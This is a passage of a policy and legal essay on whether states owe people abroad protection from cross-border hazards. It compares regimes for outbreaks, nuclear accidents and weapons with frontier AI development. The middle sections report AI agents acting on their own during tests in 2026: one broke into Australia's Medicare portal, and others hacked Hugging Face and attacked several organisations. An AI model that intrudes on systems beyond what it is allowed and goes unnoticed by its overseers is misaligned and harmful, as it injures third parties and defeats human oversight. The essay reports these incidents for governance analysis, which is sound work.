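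States must also build the capacity to detect and handle outbreaks, and the Regulations gave them five years to do it. By the deadline in June 2012, only about a fifth reported success, and more than 100 asked for an extension, which the Regulations allow. States often fell short because they were unable to comply, as Haass would have predicted. Governments mostly assess their own capacities, although more than 100 have volunteered to be evaluated by outside experts.

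WHO can act on news reports and other sources without waiting for a government to report an outbreak, and the government then has 24 hours to reply to WHO's questions. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. The Director-General can also declare an international emergency over the host government's objection, after hearing a committee of experts. This is an outside decision about how dangerous the outbreak is, not about whether the government broke its duties, and the recommendations that follow are not binding.

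COVID-19 tested these rules. Channels Television's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021) recounts that WHO's office in China noticed a press release about "viral pneumonia" on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December 2019. WHO staff also saw a media report about the cases. WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and received details on the 3rd, although the Regulations require a government to provide available information within 24 hours. WHO announced evidence of transmission between people on 21 January and declared an international emergency on the 30th.

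The Regulations contain no penalty for a late or incomplete report. In the case of COVID-19, WHO instead created an inquiry under pressure from its members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, WHO should have acted faster to stop COVID-19 pandemic, panel says* (2021). The Independent Panel, led by former heads of government from Liberia and New Zealand, compared events up to the end of March 2020 with what the Regulations required. It criticised both China and WHO for moving too slowly. China asked for a fairer and more balanced assessment, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The panel could publish its criticism but not compel China to give evidence or pay compensation. In July 2021, China rejected WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

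The panel also blamed the Regulations themselves. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes its complaint about their "step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements", which were too slow for a fast-moving virus. These requirements had helped secure states' agreement to the Regulations, since governments are more willing to report an outbreak if WHO consults them before telling everyone else.

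A government that reports an outbreak promptly may also suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and their government quickly announced it. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science. Under the Regulations, a state that blocks travel for more than 24 hours must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot order it to reopen its border. States that report early therefore have little protection, and the Regulations set no formal penalty for reporting late.

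### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed broad amendments to strengthen the Regulations. Other countries added their own proposals, which came to more than 300, and WHO's members adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. Members turned down an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency.

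The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger way to check compliance, but a softer model proposed by the African states prevailed. The new committee on implementation is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must be non-punitive. Its first meeting was due to open on 31 August 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) warned that day in *WHO*, a briefing from the campaign group Third World Network, that the draft terms of reference could weaken even the members' own oversight.

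Eleven states rejected the amendments before they took effect in September 2025. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines rejected them because they needed parliamentary approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly about sovereignty. Shideed and Barragán Montes reported in *Update from the World Health Organization* that the amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Germany had dropped its rejection by then, and Canada has since done the same. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were also outside the 184, but only because they had rejected an earlier change to the timetable and so had longer to decide.

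The American rejection is the most striking because an earlier US administration had started the process. In a joint statement of 18 July 2025, published by HHS, the US health department, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Marco Rubio said the amendments would give WHO undue influence over American health policy and "compel countries to adopt digital health documents". The claim about digital documents is wrong, since the amended text also allows paper ones. The broader objection about WHO's influence is also legally weak. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* notes that WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, and the Regulations themselves affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. Kennedy and Rubio had a stronger case in saying that the amendments expand WHO's role in emergencies, an expansion they considered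 excessive even without any power to punish.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive contamination on a colleague's shoes. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet media released a short statement.

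When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, no general treaty required states to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and the IAEA's 1985 guidelines on reporting them were voluntary. Several countries had to restrict food, but no government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union. Instead, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and the convention took effect a month after its adoption.

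Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a member state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must say what happened, when and where, and keep supplying information that could help them protect their people. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. It applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country, and the state where the accident happened judges first whether this condition is met. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though all five weapon states recognised by the NPT have said they would report them.

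The IAEA passes the information on but has no power under the Convention to inspect the site. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of both when they join, as the Soviet Union, China and the United States did.

The Convention works reasonably well when the host government wants to cooperate. Japanese authorities were in touch with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The Convention was much less useful in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The French nuclear safety institute calculated that it had probably come from between the Volga and the Urals. The IAEA asked governments in the region, but none reported an accident that could explain it. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues analysed more than a thousand measurements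 and concluded that the likeliest source was Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia has denied this, and nobody has been able to make it account for the release.

Even if the cloud came from Mayak, it is uncertain whether Russia breached the Convention. The concentrations that reached other countries were too low to harm anyone's health, so Russia could argue that the release never mattered for safety abroad. A neighbour would still want to know about such an accident, because the next one might be worse. But a state's duty under the Convention depends on how far the damage spread or could have spread, and a state that doesn't want to report an accident can resolve any doubt about this in its own favour.

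### Weapons and non-state groups

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, confessed on television to spreading nuclear technology. His smuggling network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The main treaties covered the actions of states more fully than those of private suppliers and terrorists, and Pakistan had not joined the NPT.

The Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution bars states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons for any purpose, including terrorism. They must account for and guard dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. These duties apply before anyone has been hurt, and they come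 close to Haass's demand that governments police private actors on their territory.

Resolution 1540 departs from his expectation that progress would be voluntary. The Security Council's fifteen members decided for all 191 states then in the UN, including some that had refused to join the relevant treaties. All of them had consented in a sense, because every member agrees in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. But the Council had mostly used Chapter VII for particular crises, and here it wrote general rules with no end date, as it had first done in 2001 for the financing of terrorism. India objected that the Council was taking on the powers of a legislature. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, had similar doubts but voted in favour.

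The Council was more cautious about checking what states did. It ordered them to pass laws but left the details to their national procedures, and it only "called upon" them to report within six months. In April 2006, about a year and a half after that deadline, 62 states had still not reported. The Council imposed no sanctions on them. It renewed the mandate of the committee that receives the reports, and officials organised workshops and offered help with drafting laws. This was sensible, since many of the missing states were small and had few officials to spare. More than 180 states have now reported at least once, although a report shows only what laws a state says it has, not whether anyone enforces them. The committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, does not investigate alleged violations.

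Pakistan's handling of the Khan affair shows the same limit. The government pardoned Khan the day after his confession, before the resolution existed. In September 2004 Pakistan passed a law controlling nuclear and biological exports, as the resolution required. But it would not let foreign investigators question Khan directly, so outsiders had to rely on the government's account of what it had known.

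### Reports, preparations and verdicts

States have agreed to report and prepare for hazards much more readily than they have agreed to let outsiders judge their conduct. The Early Notification Convention lets members opt out of having disputes decided in court, and the other two regimes have committees that help states comply but cannot punish them. States accept these duties partly because breaking them carries no penalty. They have therefore given up less than the number of members suggests.

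The pattern has exceptions. NPT members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, and the agency's board can find them in breach, as it did with Iran in 2025. Haass points out that the World Trade Organization has a standing mechanism for settling disputes, though its appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. In both cases, states got something valuable in return that others could withhold, such as civilian nuclear technology or access to markets. A state that warns its neighbours about an outbreak gets little in return except the hope that they will do the same.

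Outsiders also depended less on honest reporting than one would expect from the rules. Swedish workers discovered Chernobyl's radiation, a public notice alerted WHO to the pneumonia in Wuhan, and European monitoring stations detected the ruthenium. A government that knows others may find out anyway has a reason to report first, even without a legal penalty. It loses that reason if outsiders cannot detect the danger until it has caused harm.

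None of these regimes lets foreigners stop a dangerous activity or gives the people at risk a right to a hearing, so they support weaker duties than those in the trustee theories. Resolution 1540 does the most to control private actors before they cause harm, and the Council imposed it without seeking each state's agreement. It could pass because no permanent member wanted terrorists to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI institution created the same way could bind states that had never agreed to it, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

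## Does the argument carry over to frontier AI development?

Governments have agreed on duties over outbreaks, reactor accidents and smuggled weapons, but on nothing comparable for frontier AI. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that binds the states that join it. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, however, and it does not specifically address the risk of a global catastrophe. Foreigners who want a host state to answer for frontier AI therefore need an argument, which could run as follows:

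1. A state owes people abroad protection from grave harm arising in its territory.
2. Frontier AI development in its territory exposes them to a risk of such harm.
3. The state is able to control that development.
4. It is failing to do so.

If all four premises are true, the state is breaching its outward duty, and under sovereignty as responsibility it cannot dismiss foreigners' complaints as interference in its internal affairs.

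Nobody seems to have made this argument in full from sovereignty as responsibility, so testing it means assembling it from related work. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) comes closest to invoking the doctrine. It says that states must protect humans from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species", and cites paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 Outcome Document in a footnote. But the paper is about whether the law could still let people switch off an AI system that had legal rights, and it does not discuss what foreigners may demand of the state where a developer works. It also suggests that human extinction by AI would probably be a crime against humanity, which seems doubtful for an accident because the crime requires an attack on civilians.

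Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues from sovereignty in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. A technology that nobody could control, he argues, would strip every state of its sovereignty. He treats sovereignty as something states could lose, not as the source of a duty to foreigners.

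### What a state owes people abroad

The theories of trustee sovereignty provide a moral case for the first premise, and international law provides a narrower legal case. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The Court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

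Lawyers disagree about whether this duty of "due diligence", or reasonable care, applies in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reproduces a statement that the duty "derives from the principle of sovereignty". Because a state has the exclusive right to control activities in its territory, it must also act when someone uses that territory to harm others. This reasoning is very close to sovereignty as responsibility. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among the states that consider the duty binding in cyberspace.

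Kenny (2023), a research fellow in international law, thinks such claims go beyond existing law because due diligence duties are part of particular legal rules, and no universal duty creates obligations for every kind of activity. At the UN, states have agreed only on a voluntary norm for cyberspace. A UN expert group wrote in 2021 that, under this norm, states are expected to take reasonable steps within their capacity to end harmful activity in their territory.

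If Kenny is right, the United States could accept the expectation and still deny that it legally owes foreigners anything. The premise could still be true as a claim about what sovereignty involves. But the 2001 Commission defended its account of sovereignty by pointing to what states had signed, and states have signed nothing that clearly covers frontier AI development.

### Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's duty to regulate

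*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the nearest legal argument. It concludes that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI could end humanity. The argument combines the precautionary principle, which concerns how governments should act under scientific uncertainty, with the human right to life. It doesn't rely on sovereignty as responsibility, so it avoids the dispute over cyberspace.

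Druzin and colleagues begin with two technical problems. Developers may fail to give an AI system goals that match human interests, and they may be unable to stop a system more intelligent than they are. If only one of these happens, people may still be all right, because they can correct a badly behaved system that they control, and a system beyond their control may still behave well. If both happen, people may not get a second chance. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists.

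Governments developed the precautionary principle for such disagreements. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. In the 1991 climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador explained why small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues trace the principle through treaties on the climate, the sea, chemicals and biotechnology, and through trade rules that let governments provisionally restrict food imports while the evidence is incomplete. They infer that it is now a general principle of international law that also covers dangerous technologies.

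A principle that only allows governments to act would be of little use to outsiders, so Druzin and colleagues argue that it sometimes obliges them to act. They cite a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which states that sponsor seabed mining companies must take precautions even if the evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also cite a 2009 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated people's right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess an industrial hazard and inform the public.

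The right to life makes this a duty towards individuals. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on such rights, forbids arbitrary killing. It binds states, not companies, so an AI company has no direct obligations under it. But a state must also protect people from threats it did not create, including diseases and industrial accidents. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, describes a duty to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. On this reasoning, the state must act whether the danger comes from a company, its own laboratory or an AI system that nobody controls.

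The duty also extends to foreigners. In a 2017 opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused the damage originated in that state's territory. Druzin and colleagues think this clearly applies to any threat to life, including AI.

Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty from European cases about dangerous activities, such as rubbish tips and reservoirs near people's homes. In those cases, the state had to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity" and make everyone involved take practical safety measures. The state would also have to keep assessing the risk, investigate deaths and punish those at fault. Developers could not use their system's unpredictability as an excuse, since they knew about it when they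 built the system. Druzin and colleagues leave the design of the regulation to others.

They think the logical next step is to make AI developers prove that a product is safe before selling it, because developers hold most of the information. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 dispute over a pulp mill in Uruguay. It is still much more reasonable than the reversal Feinstein and Slaughter wanted, because a company that fails to prove its case loses a licence, whereas a suspected state might be bombed.

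### Where the legal argument is weak

The obvious difficulty is the legal status of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues report much of the evidence against their own argument. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body said that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a trade panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. Even the 2011 seabed opinion referred only to a "trend" towards customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst accepts precaution as a duty but confines it to the environment. A runaway AI system could damage the environment, but few people would describe it as an environmental problem.

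The right to life also has a demanding test. When someone complains that the police failed to prevent a murder, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the victim's life. Nobody could show that for an AI catastrophe of unknown date and probability. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts have relaxed the test for dangers to society at large, and cite a 2022 case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about Australia's response to rising seas. The Human Rights Committee did consider a threat ten to fifteen years away. But it found that Australia had violated other rights and not the right to life, so the case supports their reply less than they suggest.

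Foreigners face a further obstacle, because a court may find that they are outside the state's jurisdiction. In April 2024 the European Court rejected a climate complaint that six young people in Portugal had brought against more than thirty states, holding that the other countries' emissions did not place the applicants under those countries' jurisdiction. That is hard to reconcile with the Inter-American opinion, and the court would probably rule the same way on a complaint from a town threatened by a foreign AI laboratory. The town also could not easily sue the United States or China, the two states that matter most. The United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries, but customary law does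 not provide a court in which to sue them.

Other critics think the duty would do more harm than good. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that AI brings certain and substantial benefits while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence, so regulation aimed at that threat should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. This is a good reply to someone who wants to do nothing, but it does not show how much to spend or which research to stop. Sunstein's concession could also cover any imaginable disaster unless some evidence for the disaster is required.

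The strongest part of the argument is the duty to regulate activities already known to endanger life. It requires no new principle of international law, but it depends much more on evidence that frontier AI is such an activity.

### Harm that has already happened

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, searched for figures on medical spending. The American company OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, retrieved public and non-public data, and wrote a small test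 file to the server.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 before the company told anyone in Australia. The company emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and officials noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

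OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor".

A similar incident became public in July. According to Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*, OpenAI revealed that an agent had got onto the open web during a test and hacked a startup by itself. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented incident". The startup was Hugging Face, a New York-based platform where developers share AI models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) attributes the attacks to two OpenAI models acting autonomously. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable for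 such mistakes but said he would not sue for now.

The Medicare case supports the second premise by showing that developing AI in one country can injure another without any user, thief or hostile government being involved. OpenAI had not sold or released the agent, nobody ordered the intrusion, and nobody at the company seems to have noticed it for nearly eight weeks. The case is good evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems do abroad, but because the injury was to a statistics server, it is much weaker evidence that those systems could kill people there.

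It also reveals a problem with the rule in the Albanian case, under which a state is responsible for what it knowingly allows. The US government could hardly have known about a breach that OpenAI itself had missed. A government that never asks its AI companies to report incidents can usually say it did not know about them, so the duty has to include finding out about them.

### Harm that experts forecast

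Browne thinks the danger from superintelligence is comparable in scale to nuclear war. In his RUSI commentary he stresses that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being switched off, and that leading scientists see no technical means of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. In 2025 he joined more than 800 prominent figures, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in calling for a ban on building such systems until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public strongly consents. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer, have also called for greater oversight because of safety concerns.

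Researchers differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Many gave far lower numbers and some gave far higher ones. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but respondents could think this and still consider such a catastrophe very unlikely.

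In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, leaving society time to adapt. They expect ordinary precautions to keep most systems under control, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against their confidence in ordinary precautions, because one of the best-funded companies in the world missed an intrusion by its own agent. They could fairly answer that companies have always had security failures, and that this one did little direct damage and prompted Australia to plan stricter rules.

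Many governments are not especially worried either. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop held that June, reports that middle powers and emerging economies often see rogue agents and other large cross-border risks as remote, or as less urgent than dependence on foreign technology. These priorities make the argument awkward to use, because the states whose people it would benefit most are mostly asking the United States for access to AI. The priorities are not, however, evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

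### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose that a year of frontier AI development in the United States carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people, and that the deaths would be spread evenly across countries. Some researchers would consider that probability far too low, and others far too high.

- Deaths if the catastrophe happens: 1% of 8.2 billion = 82 million.
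- Expected deaths: 0.1% of 82 million = 82,000.

About 342 million people live in the United States, roughly 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the expected deaths, or 78,600, would occur elsewhere. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, combining a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies with a 1 in 1,000 chance that 82 million people do.

Each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, may tolerate up to ten times that risk to members of the public, or 1 in 10,000 a year, if a company has reduced it as far as is reasonable. But the regulator also considers how many people could die at once. It has proposed treating an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The assumed catastrophe is five times as likely as that limit and would kill more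 than a million times as many people.

The example also shows why foreigners might want a claim of their own. The catastrophe would endanger Americans just as much as anyone else, so the US government already has a reason to prevent it. But if the government counted only American lives, it would count about 3,400 expected deaths instead of 82,000. It would then credit any safety measure with about one twenty-fourth of the lives it would save, and might reject a measure whose benefits to the world clearly justified its cost.

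A defender of the industry could object that the calculation leaves out the lives AI might save, for example by speeding up medical research. If the expected number saved exceeded 82,000, the work would be worth the risk overall. This is a serious objection to stopping the work but a poor one to asking how the developer manages the risk, because people who might die in an accident can reasonably ask whether an easy precaution would protect them, even if they also stand to gain from the project.

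The assumed risk falls well short of the Commission's standard for anticipatory military action, "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". Eighty-two million deaths would be large scale on anyone's definition, but a 0.1% chance is not "likely", even if every expert accepted that figure. There is also no clear evidence for the figure. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of valves, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. If the true chance were 0.001%, the expected deaths would drop to 820, and nobody can tell from today's evidence which probability is closer to the truth.

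### Can the host state control the work?

The United States showed that it can intervene when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, according to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which notes that people abroad reacted mainly with alarm at Washington's "kill switch" over AI. This power makes the third premise plausible, but many other countries fear it. Blocking outside access also doesn't stop a company from testing a model itself, and the Medicare agent was in a test.

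Developing a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which a government can find and inspect. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, notes that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have the energy, computing power, data, skilled staff and capital to develop one. He proposes binding international rules only for models that are both trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and much more capable than earlier models. But he warns that capable models are starting to run on smaller devices, so governments may be able to control AI through a few large facilities only for a short time.

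States already have less control over models whose weights are public. Chinese companies release several of their leading models this way, and Beijing could block future releases but could not recall models that are already out. Druzin and colleagues go much further, writing that anyone with enough computing power can run AI and that the barriers are falling fast. They offer this as a reason for urgent regulation, but it weakens the case for the duty they propose, because a state cannot owe the world control over something that people can build in a basement. People cannot yet build the most capable new models that way, so the premise of state control holds for now.

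An American official could argue that control would achieve nothing, because Chinese developers would carry on. Druzin and colleagues describe states and companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each competes although all would be better off if they all held back. The official would be right to worry that a long halt to development might only move the danger to another country. But the argument does not apply to incident reports or basic security, which slow a developer very little and reduce the danger from American laboratories whatever China does.

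### What would count as failing?

A government could fail by having no rules, by having rules that are too weak, or by not enforcing the ones it has. The main requirements now in force are these:

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | No general federal safety law for frontier developers; a California law in force since January 2026 | Rules on generative AI services since 2023; labelling rules since September 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
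| What developers must do | The largest must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state | Assess the security of many public services and register them; label AI-generated content | For the most capable models: test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents |
| Main gap for people abroad | Most kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured | The 2023 rules exempt work not offered to the public in China | The Act concerns models on the EU market and exempts much testing before release |

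All three have some rules, although the United States comes closest to having none at the federal level. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted its present law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. In July 2025, after their criticism, the EU published a voluntary code of practice under which developers assess the risk of losing control of their models.

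Whether rules are weak depends on the comparison. All three fall short of the European Court's list for dangerous activities, because none requires a company to get a safety licence before it trains a frontier model. None falls short of what comparable states do, but that test would let governments excuse one another by being equally lax. A fairer test is how a government treats other hazards of a similar size. The United States does not let a company start up a nuclear reactor without a licence, so it should be able to explain why it requires none for a project whose own developers call it potentially catastrophic.

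American lawyers find weaknesses in existing liability law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. MLex (2026) reports that American states are looking to general laws as a basis for investigating incidents involving AI agents. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend thought this sensible but warned that AI-specific laws are still needed.

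The Medicare breach illustrates this weakness. It killed and injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, and even if it had, the report would have gone to Californian officials rather than Australian ones. Australia's government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. According to Information Age, official advisers have also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The legislation is due in 2027. It may protect Australians from companies that do business in Australia, but it cannot replace a regulator in the country where the testing takes place.

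Lack of enforcement is the hardest failure for outsiders to prove. They can read a country's published laws, but they cannot see whether an inspector visited a laboratory or whether a company followed its own safety framework. The European Commission has had its powers over frontier models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it uses them. Better evidence of lax enforcement would be a known breach that officials ignored, or a series of similar incidents after which nothing changed. A single accident would not settle the matter, since accidents can happen even under a careful regulator.

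On the present evidence, the fourth premise is true of some modest duties. The United States could require its developers to tell a foreign government promptly when one of their systems breaks into that country's computers. This would be a very small burden, and Australia has shown why it is needed. It is much harder to say that the United States is failing to prevent a catastrophe, because experts disagree about both how likely one is and which rules would make it less likely.

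## What could outsiders claim, and who could decide that a state has failed?

Suppose a government is failing in its outward duty over frontier AI. Its developers' AI agents have broken into computers in several countries, and it neither makes the companies report such incidents nor checks how they run their tests. Foreigners could respond with anything from a letter asking questions to an embargo. The proof they need should depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do, much as it does on the sliding scale that Evans proposed for weapons programmes. An embargo should need more proof than a letter, because a needless embargo could put thousands of people out of work, while a needless letter would take up an afternoon of some officials' time.

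| Outside claim | Best support | Example for frontier AI | What foreigners should have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Duty to prevent cross-border harm; Benvenisti's duty to account to outsiders | The government passes developers' incident reports to the countries affected | That the work could plausibly affect them |
| Explanation | Benvenisti | It says why a company may train a frontier model without a licence | That its policy exposes them to some risk |
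| Consultation | Benvenisti; Criddle and Fox-Decent | It hears foreign governments before a company releases a very capable model's weights | A plausible risk of significant harm abroad |
| Inspection | Luban's responsibility to humanity | A joint team tests the model and reads the security logs | A plausible risk that the host's own reports cannot settle |
| Agreed limits | Responsibility to humanity; Haass's sovereign obligation | States agree not to train models above a certain size until they have passed set tests | Good grounds to think the limits would reduce the danger |
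| Sanctions | Conditional sovereignty, including Luban's version | Other states withhold chips until the government adopts safety rules | Breach of a definite duty, and a refusal to put it right |
| Force | The 2001 just-cause threshold | An attack on a data centre | Clear evidence of likely large-scale killing, and the other five tests |

The 2005 version of the responsibility to protect supports none of these claims unless somebody is using AI to commit one of the four crimes.

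### Information, reasons and a hearing

Foreigners should need little proof to ask for information, because the developer and the host government hold most of the evidence. A government that kept its incident records secret and then objected that foreigners had no proof would be benefiting from its own secrecy. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a wider problem that the UN's new panel of AI experts saw in July: governments need science to regulate AI well, but they may miss their chance to act if they wait for conclusive findings.

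The European Commission has come closest to making such a claim. In October 2026 it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail, including whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that officials had already found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

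The European Commission did not address these questions to the United States or accuse Washington of failing in any responsibility. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said the aim was to make sure that "companies follow the AI Act rules". The EU has power over the two companies because they offer their models in Europe, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. This is ordinary jurisdiction over a market, and the threat of large fines makes it much firmer than any theory of trusteeship.

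A claim under the AI Act may also be narrower than one based on responsibility, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission might still treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. A claim based on responsibility would cover such tests, because an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the company meant to sell the agent. Such a claim also matters more to a country that has no large market to close, such as Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach almost three months late.

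Some governments will refuse even a polite question because they fear what will follow. In 2001, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty observed that some states were refusing the mildest kinds of preventive help because they feared it would lead to intervention. The commission said that outsiders should be frank about which of their measures are inducements and which are threats, and that states should understand that refusing help makes coercion more likely. The first point is good advice, but the second would confirm a reluctant government's fears.

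With AI, it would be better to promise that nobody will use an honest incident report as grounds for sanctions. Some aviation authorities learn about many more errors because they give limited protection from penalties to pilots who report their own. The drawback is that foreigners could not base sanctions on these reports, which would be some of their best evidence of a failure.

### Inspection and agreed limits

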